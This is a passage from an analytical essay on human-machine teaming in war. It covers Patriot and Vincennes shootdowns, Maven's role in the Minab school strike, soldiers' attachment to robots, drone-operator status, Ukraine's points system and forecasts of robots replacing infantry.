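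It is harder to tell whether the infantry share it. Medics and commanders choose the robot, and a badly wounded soldier may have no say. The alternative is often a car carrying a driver and a medic, which has a good chance of being hit. Choosing the robot shows that medics and commanders think it is less risky than the car, but the risk may still be high. The 80 percent figure covers only how casualties traveled. To compare the risks, outsiders would need the brigade to publish how many survived the journey by robot and by car, with similar wounds and over similar routes.

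## When crews followed or overruled automated systems in combat

Ukrainian operators steer most of their ground robots themselves, so those missions can't show whether people defer to a machine's judgment. Air-defense crews use much more automated equipment and have had to decide in combat whether to rely on it. After US crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003, investigators compared what the crews believed with what their equipment showed.

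### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main missile-defense system, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where different kinds of objects are easier to confuse. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told crews not to use automatic mode. The army changed this guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for a person to manage each step.

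#### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Patriot sent the object an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew believed they were under attack and launched a missile, which killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

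The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and knew little about the air traffic around them.

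The British board of inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two accounts may start counting at different moments. The crew could perhaps have checked with the neighboring battery in a minute, but in 10 seconds they could only have trusted the symbol or ignored it. The board thought waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because Patriot would have reclassified it as the aircraft's path changed.

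It is also unclear how much the crew had to do. In the British account, they decided to fire and launched the missile. Hawley's later account implies that the battery was in automatic mode, in which case the missile would have launched even if they did nothing.

The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Even so, automation bias is a doubtful label for what this crew did, because they had very little evidence that the system was wrong. The West Point cadets who resisted bad advice could at least check it against a picture of the aircraft. The army is more open to criticism than the crew. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some of the objects it tracked, but that this information was never included in operator training.

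#### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only that the batteries prepare. The first available launcher fired at once and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

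According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight.

The director in this case gave an order whose effect had changed with the mode, and the safeguard that commanders had just added made that mistake possible. The director had formal authority and nobody deferred to advice, but a person can't really direct a machine without knowing what state it is in.

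#### A reliable system with a high error rate

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were the friendly jets, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. That is one mistaken shootdown per 20,500 sorties. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a system can identify almost every aircraft correctly even if nearly a fifth of its shots are mistakes.

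A crew needs to know how often each type of alarm is real, because some types can be more reliable than others. Patriot's ballistic-missile alarms led to nine correct engagements and one mistaken one. The only target that US crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was actually a British Tornado jet.

The board called for more operator control, along with new displays, software and training. Britain decided to check every aircraft's transponder after takeoff and to make the Tornado's cockpit warnings cover every kind of transponder failure. The US Army rewrote Patriot's software and tried moving the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger coordination center at battalion headquarters. Hawley found that mistaken shootdowns like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested these changes. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the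 required standard.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. The official US inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support their claim that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

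Aegis tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, but people decided what the aircraft were, and the captain had to turn a key before the missiles could fire. The data on the ship's tapes differed sharply from what the crew reported.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude just before firing | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | Around 7,800 feet and descending |
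| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and increasing |
| Transponder | A code in the mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3 nautical miles from its center line | Off the usual airline path and moving to attack |

The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began when a separate device for reading transponders briefly showed the military code. The operator had left the device pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. After that, the petty officer who passed on information about air contacts kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, although the display at that station would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser repeated the reports without checking the nearest console and later explained,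 "I had no reason to doubt them." Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort the evidence to fit what they expect.

One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat. During that time the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of its guns jammed, and was turning so hard that books fell off the consoles. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

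#### What Aegis could and could not tell the crew

The crew had no correct identification to reject. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in endorsing the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not tell how big an aircraft was. The civilian-type code did not prove that the plane was civilian, since Iranian military planes had used such codes and had sometimes flown along airline routes.

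The inquiry supports a narrower version of the claim by Kahn and colleagues, because it found that the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information. Even this is uncertain, because the senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it would have settled the question.

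The crew trusted one momentary reading too much and a steady stream of accurate data too little, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion fits the whole case. They also confused their own guesses with the machine's data. An operator labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, so anyone who looked up saw a colleague's mistake displayed by the computer. The screen also could not show altitude as it changed.

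The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it was not heading for the Sides, it was emitting no radar signals, and F-14s had limited ability to attack ships. The Sides's captain had an easier decision, since the aircraft was flying toward the other ship.

The inquiry recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft automatically. It also suggested exercises in which some target drones would imitate airliners. Nobody was disciplined, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

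These reforms were meant to make crews pay more attention to the machine's data, whereas the Patriot reformers wanted crews to question the machine more. A general instruction to trust automation more, or less, would have been wrong for one of the two groups. Having more people in a control room helps only if they check the data independently. The Vincennes crew made their mistake in the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, which was similar in concept to the coordination center the army tested for Patriot.

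### GIS Arta and Maven

Newer software can recommend what to attack as well as track objects. GIS Arta is a Ukrainian program for directing artillery. Kahn and colleagues group it with Delta and Kropyva, two other Ukrainian systems that combine data from battlefield sensors, let users search it and offer algorithmic recommendations. Whether using such software makes a gun crew part of a minotaur depends on whether an officer reviews each recommendation and what happens to a crew that declines one.

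The US Maven Smart System uses computer vision and machine learning to find possible targets in data from many sources. Before 2026, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco's earlier research for this comparison.

The saving is impressive, but it also reduces the human attention available for each target. Suppose a staff has to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift:

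20 people × 720 minutes / 1,000 targets = 14.4 minutes per target

With 2,000 people, the same shift would allow 24 hours of work on each target. Much of that work was probably searching and copying, which software can do better. But an army that automates it risks also cutting the step where someone questions the answer.

The United States used Maven on a very large scale in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. According to The Decoder, Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Kahn and colleagues write that information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders for a decision reached them in minutes. In these accounts, the software recommends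 and a commander decides, so Maven had less formal authority than Patriot in automatic mode.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, at least one American missile hit a primary school next to a naval base in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder reports that about 120 children died, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

By March, a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, two US officials told reporters for The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. According to later accounts, the United States had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant computer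 systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder.

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review of a strike on an Iranian school blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relays these findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates AI's role, which was only one of several causes the officials gave.

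Palantir, the company behind Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Both companies could be right even if the military relied too much on AI, because software that is working properly can pass on an outdated record, and a person can make the final decision without checking anything.

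The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own account. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the subsequent delay to failures that went back years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month, according to Stewart and Ali (2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

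Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad conditions, Air Force Times reports. Those figures are old, and the software may be much better now. They are also only partly relevant, because a program can recognize a building perfectly and still show a label from the years when the navy used it. The machine may have been displaying a person's mistake, as with the "F-14" on the Vincennes's screen.

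To show automation bias, the inquiry would have to establish that whoever approved the target relied on the software despite having time to check a recent image or the analyst's note. If neither the image nor the note was available, the old record could have misled 2,000 people as easily as 20, although someone on a larger staff might have thought to ask for a new image.

### Advice as an order

The Tornado case best supports Sparrow and Henschke's claim that a machine's advice comes to work like an order. The rules allowed the crew to fire but, as far as the British summary shows, did not require it. Their training and the apparent danger left them little reason to refuse. But a human lookout shouting "missile" might have had the same effect, so the case is better evidence that urgent warnings are hard to refuse than that machines have special authority.

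The other cases support the claim less. A misunderstood command led to the loss of the F/A-18, and the Vincennes crew deferred mainly to one another. Reports of over-reliance in Minab would fit the claim well, but so far they come from officials describing a document that nobody outside the government can check. The army's treatment of the tactical director is also evidence against the claim. Its board wanted to punish the officer for failing to stop the machine, so officially the officer was still supposed to be in charge, even though training had encouraged crews to trust the machine.

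These cases don't show how often crews rely on machines wisely, because a downed airliner leads to an inquiry and a correctly ignored false alarm usually doesn't. For Patriot, we would need to know how many friendly aircraft, besides the two that were shot down, the system misclassified while the crew held fire. If there were none, crews followed every such error, but if there were 48, they followed only 2 out of 50. The Vincennes's tapes recorded many of the operators' button presses second by second, so armed forces could look for such cases in similar recordings from days when nothing went wrong.

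## Attachment, status and jobs in serving units

Interviews are less precise than an inquiry into a shootdown, which reconstructs a few minutes in great detail, but they can cover the months in which soldiers clean a machine, repair it, lose it and get another. Nearly all the machines discussed in these interviews were remotely controlled, so soldiers who grew attached to one were not responding to autonomous decisions.

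### Naming and mourning

For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they worked with. Robots such as the TALON let a technician look at a bomb or pull it apart from a safe distance. If the robot failed, a technician often had to put on a bomb suit and walk up to the device.

The 22 men and one woman were aged 22 to 49 and had served 13 years on average. Fifteen were in the Army. Carpenter recruited them in 2011, mostly through other participants, and paid each $35. She met nine in coffee shops and spoke to the others over Skype, for about an hour each. She and a colleague labeled the transcripts separately and compared their labels, and two serving bomb technicians reviewed the findings.

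All 23 defined a robot as a tool, device or machine, but many also treated their own as something more. One sergeant called his TALON Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while it took explosives apart. A team that slept in its truck kept the robot in the aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle with. After Danielle blew up, the team voted to name later robots after film stars and musicians.

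Technicians mixed jokes with real feeling when they mourned robots. An airman described a sense of loss when something happened to a robot, but said it was much weaker than what he felt when a friend was wounded. After a bomb destroyed another technician's robot, a sign appeared at the base with the man's name and the question "Why did you kill me?" A Navy senior chief said he felt anger, some melancholy, and relief that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team, then added, "Poor little fella." He was angry partly because losing the robot brought him a step closer to having to leave the truck himself.

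PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* reports that some soldiers told Carpenter they had held a funeral for a robot. The Christian Science Monitor reports that American soldiers have also given robots Purple Hearts and 21-gun salutes. It is hard to know how seriously to take these rituals, because a mock funeral may express grief for the robot or celebrate a day on which nobody died.

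Soldiers didn't usually feel affection for their robots. One soldier said his team felt mostly anger and frustration toward its robot, if anything, because the robot kept losing its radio link and sometimes spun in circles for no apparent reason.

### Did attachment change decisions?

Carpenter's participants reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions, but the sergeant who named his robot Elly answered "yes and no". He would always risk a robot before a person. But every robot had its own quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another's. This was more a reluctance to lose a familiar tool than affection. Handlers of the kind Wood proposes might feel the same reluctance.

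Carpenter was more worried than her findings seem to justify. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she told PBS. The University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports more cautiously that she wondered whether attachment could compromise outcomes.

The interviews can't settle the question. Carpenter did not observe any missions, and a technician might not notice hesitating for a few seconds, or might not want to admit it to a researcher. The participants had also mostly faced an easy choice, between risking a robot and risking a person. A harder test would be to give a team two working robots, one familiar and one new, and record which it sent to the more dangerous bomb. The study is good evidence that attachment happens, but not of how common it is, because the participants recruited one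 another and some probably shared the same stories and jokes.

### "A hunk of iron"

Reuters visited NC13, the Ukrainian company of armed robots, for a report published in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post carried the report as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. It opens with a quotation that seems to contradict what Carpenter heard: robots need no food, water or logs for a shelter, "we don't need to feel for them," and each is "a hunk of iron sent to do the job".

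Other Ukrainian soldiers say similar things. A soldier with the callsign Disney told Forces News that it felt good to watch footage of explosive robots blowing up, because "they don't have families". Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* quotes an operator who said his life was worth roughly 15 million hryvnias to the state, compared with about one million for a robot.

But someone from the same brigade has said nearly the opposite. For *How Ukrainian Soldiers and Their Drones Became the Frontline's Unstoppable Duo*, Olley photographed a 22-year-old with the callsign Bar, who had worked with a Termit supply robot since the brigade's first robot unit formed. Bar called ground robots "our brothers-in-arms" and said his unit recovered even destroyed ones, often by sending another robot to tow them. He is probably the same Bar whom Reuters met as NC13's deputy commander, a 23-year-old former bartender.

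The robot's purpose may explain much of this difference. NC13's explosive robots are supposed to be destroyed, so soldiers have little time to get to know one. Bar's Termit and the American bomb-disposal robots were supposed to come back.

Even supply robots don't last long in the worst sectors. A Ukrainian soldier told NV that one survives three or four missions near Kupiansk and 15 to 20 elsewhere. At the pace of one Termit, 18 trips a month, a robot would last about a week near Kupiansk and about a month elsewhere. The American sergeant had already had his robot for four months. Repairs could make a robot last considerably longer, so soldiers in a unit that recovers its wrecks, as Bar's does, have more time to get attached.

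Price probably matters too, because it is easier to be casual about a machine that the army can quickly replace. Zakharchenko (2026), in *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?*, puts the price of a Ukrainian robot at about 300,000 hryvnias, or around $7,000. In 2008, Lin and colleagues put the price of military robots at $100,000 or more.

The interviewers also asked different questions. Carpenter asked bomb technicians about their robots for most of an hour, and Olley was looking for a bond between soldiers and machines. Disney and the operator who counted hryvnias were comparing robots with dead soldiers, and almost anyone making that comparison would call a robot a piece of metal. RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026) describes an officer who decided to replace people with "iron" after many flamethrower operators did not return from missions. He was expressing his feelings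 for those operators more than a view of robots when he chose that word.

An American Army staff sergeant was just as blunt, telling Carpenter that his unit used robots "because they're expendable". The contrast between the two armies is therefore probably smaller than it seems from the quotations. Asking the same Ukrainian soldiers about both explosive and supply robots would help show how much their attitudes depend on the type of robot.

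### A medal for drone operators

Working with machines can also change how soldiers rank one another. In February 2013 US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators, cyber specialists and others whose extraordinary achievements directly affected combat, wherever they were. People flew the drones remotely and decided when to fire.

Panetta argued that drones and cyber systems had changed how wars are fought, and that a person far from the battlefield could now change the course of a battle. Existing combat medals did not suit such work because they generally required recipients to have been in or near the fighting.

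The opposition came mainly from veterans' organizations, such as the Veterans of Foreign Wars, and from members of Congress. Many of them accepted that drone operators deserved recognition but objected that the Pentagon had ranked the new medal above the Bronze Star, which can recognize valor under fire, and the Purple Heart, which goes to people wounded or killed by the enemy.

Both sides had a point, but a single order of rank has to put either effect on the battle or personal risk first. Panetta was thinking of effect, and a drone operator may well influence a battle more than a rifleman does. The operator in Nevada faced almost no personal risk, though, which was what the veterans had in mind.

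Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, stopped production of the medal in March and canceled it in April, before anyone had received it. He proposed a small device to attach to existing medals instead. In 2016 the Pentagon introduced an "R" device, for "remote", to recognize direct effects on combat from a distance. Drone operators could then receive credit without being ranked above the wounded.

The veterans' objection would be much weaker in Ukraine, where operators are often in danger themselves. One FPV pilot told Olley that he worked about three kilometers from the front and that Russian crews hunted people like him. Another drone operator had moved that morning because 14 FPV drones had hit his position.

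### Drone crews among pilots

Promotions are better evidence of standing than medals, because they affect pay and careers. In a 2013 study for the Brookings Institution, Bradley Hoagland, a US Air Force colonel, found that over about five years drone pilots had a promotion rate to major roughly 13 percent lower than that of other officers. Drone pilots were also leaving at about three times the rate of other pilots.

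In 2014, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also reported low promotion rates for drone pilots. Air Force officials told the auditors that commanders had tended to transfer their less competitive pilots to drones. If so, promotion boards could have treated every candidate fairly and still promoted drone pilots at a lower rate. But such transfers would also suggest that drone work had low standing, since commanders were unlikely to send their weaker pilots to the job they considered most important.

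Drone crews also worked such long hours that they had little time for the courses that help officers get promoted. The promotion figures therefore reflect workload as well as prestige, and the two are hard to separate. The drone pilots were competing for promotion with other officers, not with their aircraft.

Ukrainian robot operators sometimes rank themselves below the infantry. A supply robot operator, callsign Koala, described her unit to Olley as the infantry's support crew and said, "Without infantry, we're nothing." She had asked to join the brigade partly because it had a robot unit, so she doesn't seem to have considered the job second-rate.

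### Points for confirmed results

Ukraine has drone units compete for equipment. Under a points system that began in 2024, a unit uploads video of a strike, officials check it, and the unit receives points that it can spend on drones and other equipment in an online market. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points, and a Vampire heavy bomber drone cost 43. The government can change the point values to influence what units attack. It raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points to 6, and later to 12.

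By late 2025 the government had extended the system to some other tasks, including supplying troops by robot. In April 2026 an operator from the Khartiia Brigade with the callsign Gurni told Zakharchenko that the state rewarded units for supply and evacuation missions with ground robots, and that it might introduce similar rewards for combat.

If the state rewarded units for each mission, they could earn more by carrying less per trip. Gurni's battalion had delivered over 25 tons in over 80 missions, or about 300 kilograms per trip. A unit could double its reward by halving each load and making twice as many trips, but this would also double the robots' exposure to Russian drones. Nothing in Gurni's account suggests that his battalion did this. Rewarding units by weight and distance would remove the incentive, at least for supplies.

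The system can also widen the gap between units. A unit with good drones hits more targets, earns more points and buys more good drones. An equally skilled unit in a quiet sector may fall behind because it has fewer targets.

Units compete, although it is hard to say how much the points contribute. In Euromaidan Press' *Armor can barely reach Ukraine's front now*, a commander says his brigade rose from about 22nd to third among Ukraine's Territorial Defense forces on a leaderboard of strike results. The FPV pilot who worked near the front told Olley that another crew sometimes beat his to a target. Gurni described "a bit of friendly competition" over who could be first to use a new method successfully. That may help explain why Ukrainian units have made so many conflicting claims to be first.

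Some of the competition is less friendly. In 2025 soldiers complained that units were trying to claim one another's hits or attacking already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Another pilot's account suggests a more serious risk. He was already flying toward a target when he heard that commanders had canceled the mission because the target was poorly confirmed. He attacked anyway and hit what turned out to be an ammunition depot. He didn't mention points as a motive, but under a system that rewards results, the strike would count as a success even though he disobeyed orders.

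Soldiers and units also cooperate a good deal. The same pilot credited his hits to the scouts who found the targets and the analysts who checked them. Zinkevych told Tucha that the 3rd Assault Brigade's supply company, Nova, also helps the rest of the corps. NC13 uses its own resources to run courses for other brigades, even though those units might later outrank it.

### Biletskyi's forecast

According to the Lowy Institute, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, argued that units that actively use ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026. He argued that the reduction could eventually reach 80 percent.

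The claim about how many soldiers robots could replace has changed as people have repeated it. In March, Kohanets's *Ground Robots Could Replace One-Third of Troops* gave the figure as up to a third of the infantry on the line of contact, with the remaining infantry becoming an elite force. In April, the armed forces as a whole planned to replace up to 30 percent of personnel in the hardest sectors, according to a Politico report cited by NV. By September, the corps wanted to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year, Reuters reported. These figures cover different groups of soldiers. A unit could also need fewer infantry without removing anyone from the front, for example if it was already short of soldiers.

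Many Ukrainian units are, as Livingstone reported. Suppose a company should have 100 infantry and has 55.

| | Infantry needed | Infantry available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 100 | 55 | 45 too few |
| After a 30 percent cut | 70 | 55 | 15 too few |
| After an 80 percent cut | 20 | 55 | 35 too many |

With a 30 percent cut, the company would still be short of soldiers, so nobody would lose a post and the robots would mostly fill vacancies.

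The two percentages also require robots to do different work. Suppose 30 of the 100 soldiers carry supplies and casualties, and 70 hold positions. Robots could reach the 30 percent target by taking over all the carrying, which they already do on a large scale in some brigades. To reach 80 percent, they would also have to replace 50 of the 70 soldiers holding positions, which is much harder.

Biletskyi's best argument is that infantry work has already shrunk. He told Reuters that the constant threat from drones had left the infantry performing only 10 percent of the tasks it once did. But the remaining tasks may be the hardest to give to a machine.

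#### What had happened by late 2026

In September the one-third cut was still a goal, with less than four months left. Robots carried out far more missions in the fall than in the spring, but the ministry's record figure for October covered supply and evacuation. None of these reports compares the number of infantry posts before and after robots arrived, so they don't show how close the corps came to its target.

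The events of that fall gave little support to the more ambitious forecast. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that in September Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defense minister, set a goal of taking a Russian position without infantry within a year. Officials had already announced such a capture in April, so Fedorov either did not count it or meant something more demanding. In early November, the corps's attack with 28 robots failed. Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. More robots would help with supply but would not by themselves solve the problem of holding ground.

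Some units still had too few robots even for supply. NV reported that the Khartiia Corps converted assault robots into supply carriers, which suggests that supply was the more urgent job.

#### Why the infantry are still needed

Critics of the forecast mostly accept that robots save lives but dispute that they can take over the infantry's main work. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* points to small groups of Russian soldiers who slip past Ukrainian positions into towns. Ukrainian soldiers then have to clear the buildings and stay there. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, agrees that robots already make it possible to take some people off the front line, but says they can't yet replace people at scale. Robots also struggle with physical obstacles, according to Reuters.

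Holding ground is difficult for robots even in the open. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, says using ground drones to hold territory is like using tanks without infantry. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, and that someone has to replace the batteries. The best counterexample is the robotic machine gun that guarded an intersection for 45 days, but it was one robot and needed frequent servicing.

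Gurni also objected that technology can be deceived and that "where there is no infantry, it is not yet our territory." The second objection is partly a matter of definition, but it is also practical, because a robot can stop an enemy from crossing a field but can't search a cellar or talk to villagers.

Machines also create new jobs near the front. In Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas*, a drone battalion commander says operators need generators, batteries and a satellite link, which someone has to carry to the position and set up. Russian drones had destroyed 14 of his unit's vehicles, and one of his company commanders took a machine gun into Pokrovsk in case of a firefight. As with robotic breaching, any count of infantry posts saved should subtract these new ones.

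### Rivals for machines

So far, there is much more evidence of people competing with each other over machines than of soldiers competing against machines. Veterans and drone operators argued over a medal, pilots competed for promotion, and Ukrainian crews race for targets and points. Units also compete for the robots themselves. RBC-Ukraine reports that the officer who wanted to replace flamethrower operators built his company around the first Krampus robots, which his team had "snatched" for itself.

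Rivalry with the machine is harder to find. Carpenter's bomb technicians are a good test, because many had chosen the job for its challenge, and the robot took over the most challenging part, working on the bomb. They still agreed that a robot should go instead of a person whenever possible. Carpenter did not ask directly whether they felt displaced, but she heard many other complaints about the robots, so serious resentment would probably have come up. Koala said her ideal ground robot would fully replace a soldier at the front, so that nobody had to die, although she considered this unrealistic.

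Both groups were thinking about work that could kill them, and Ukraine has more infantry posts than people to fill them. Soldiers might see robots quite differently in a full-strength peacetime army, where the posts that robots replaced would be safe and come with a salary and a pension. In the example of the company with 55 infantry, soldiers would start competing with robots for posts only when robots had cut the number of infantry needed by more than 45 percent, leaving more soldiers than posts.
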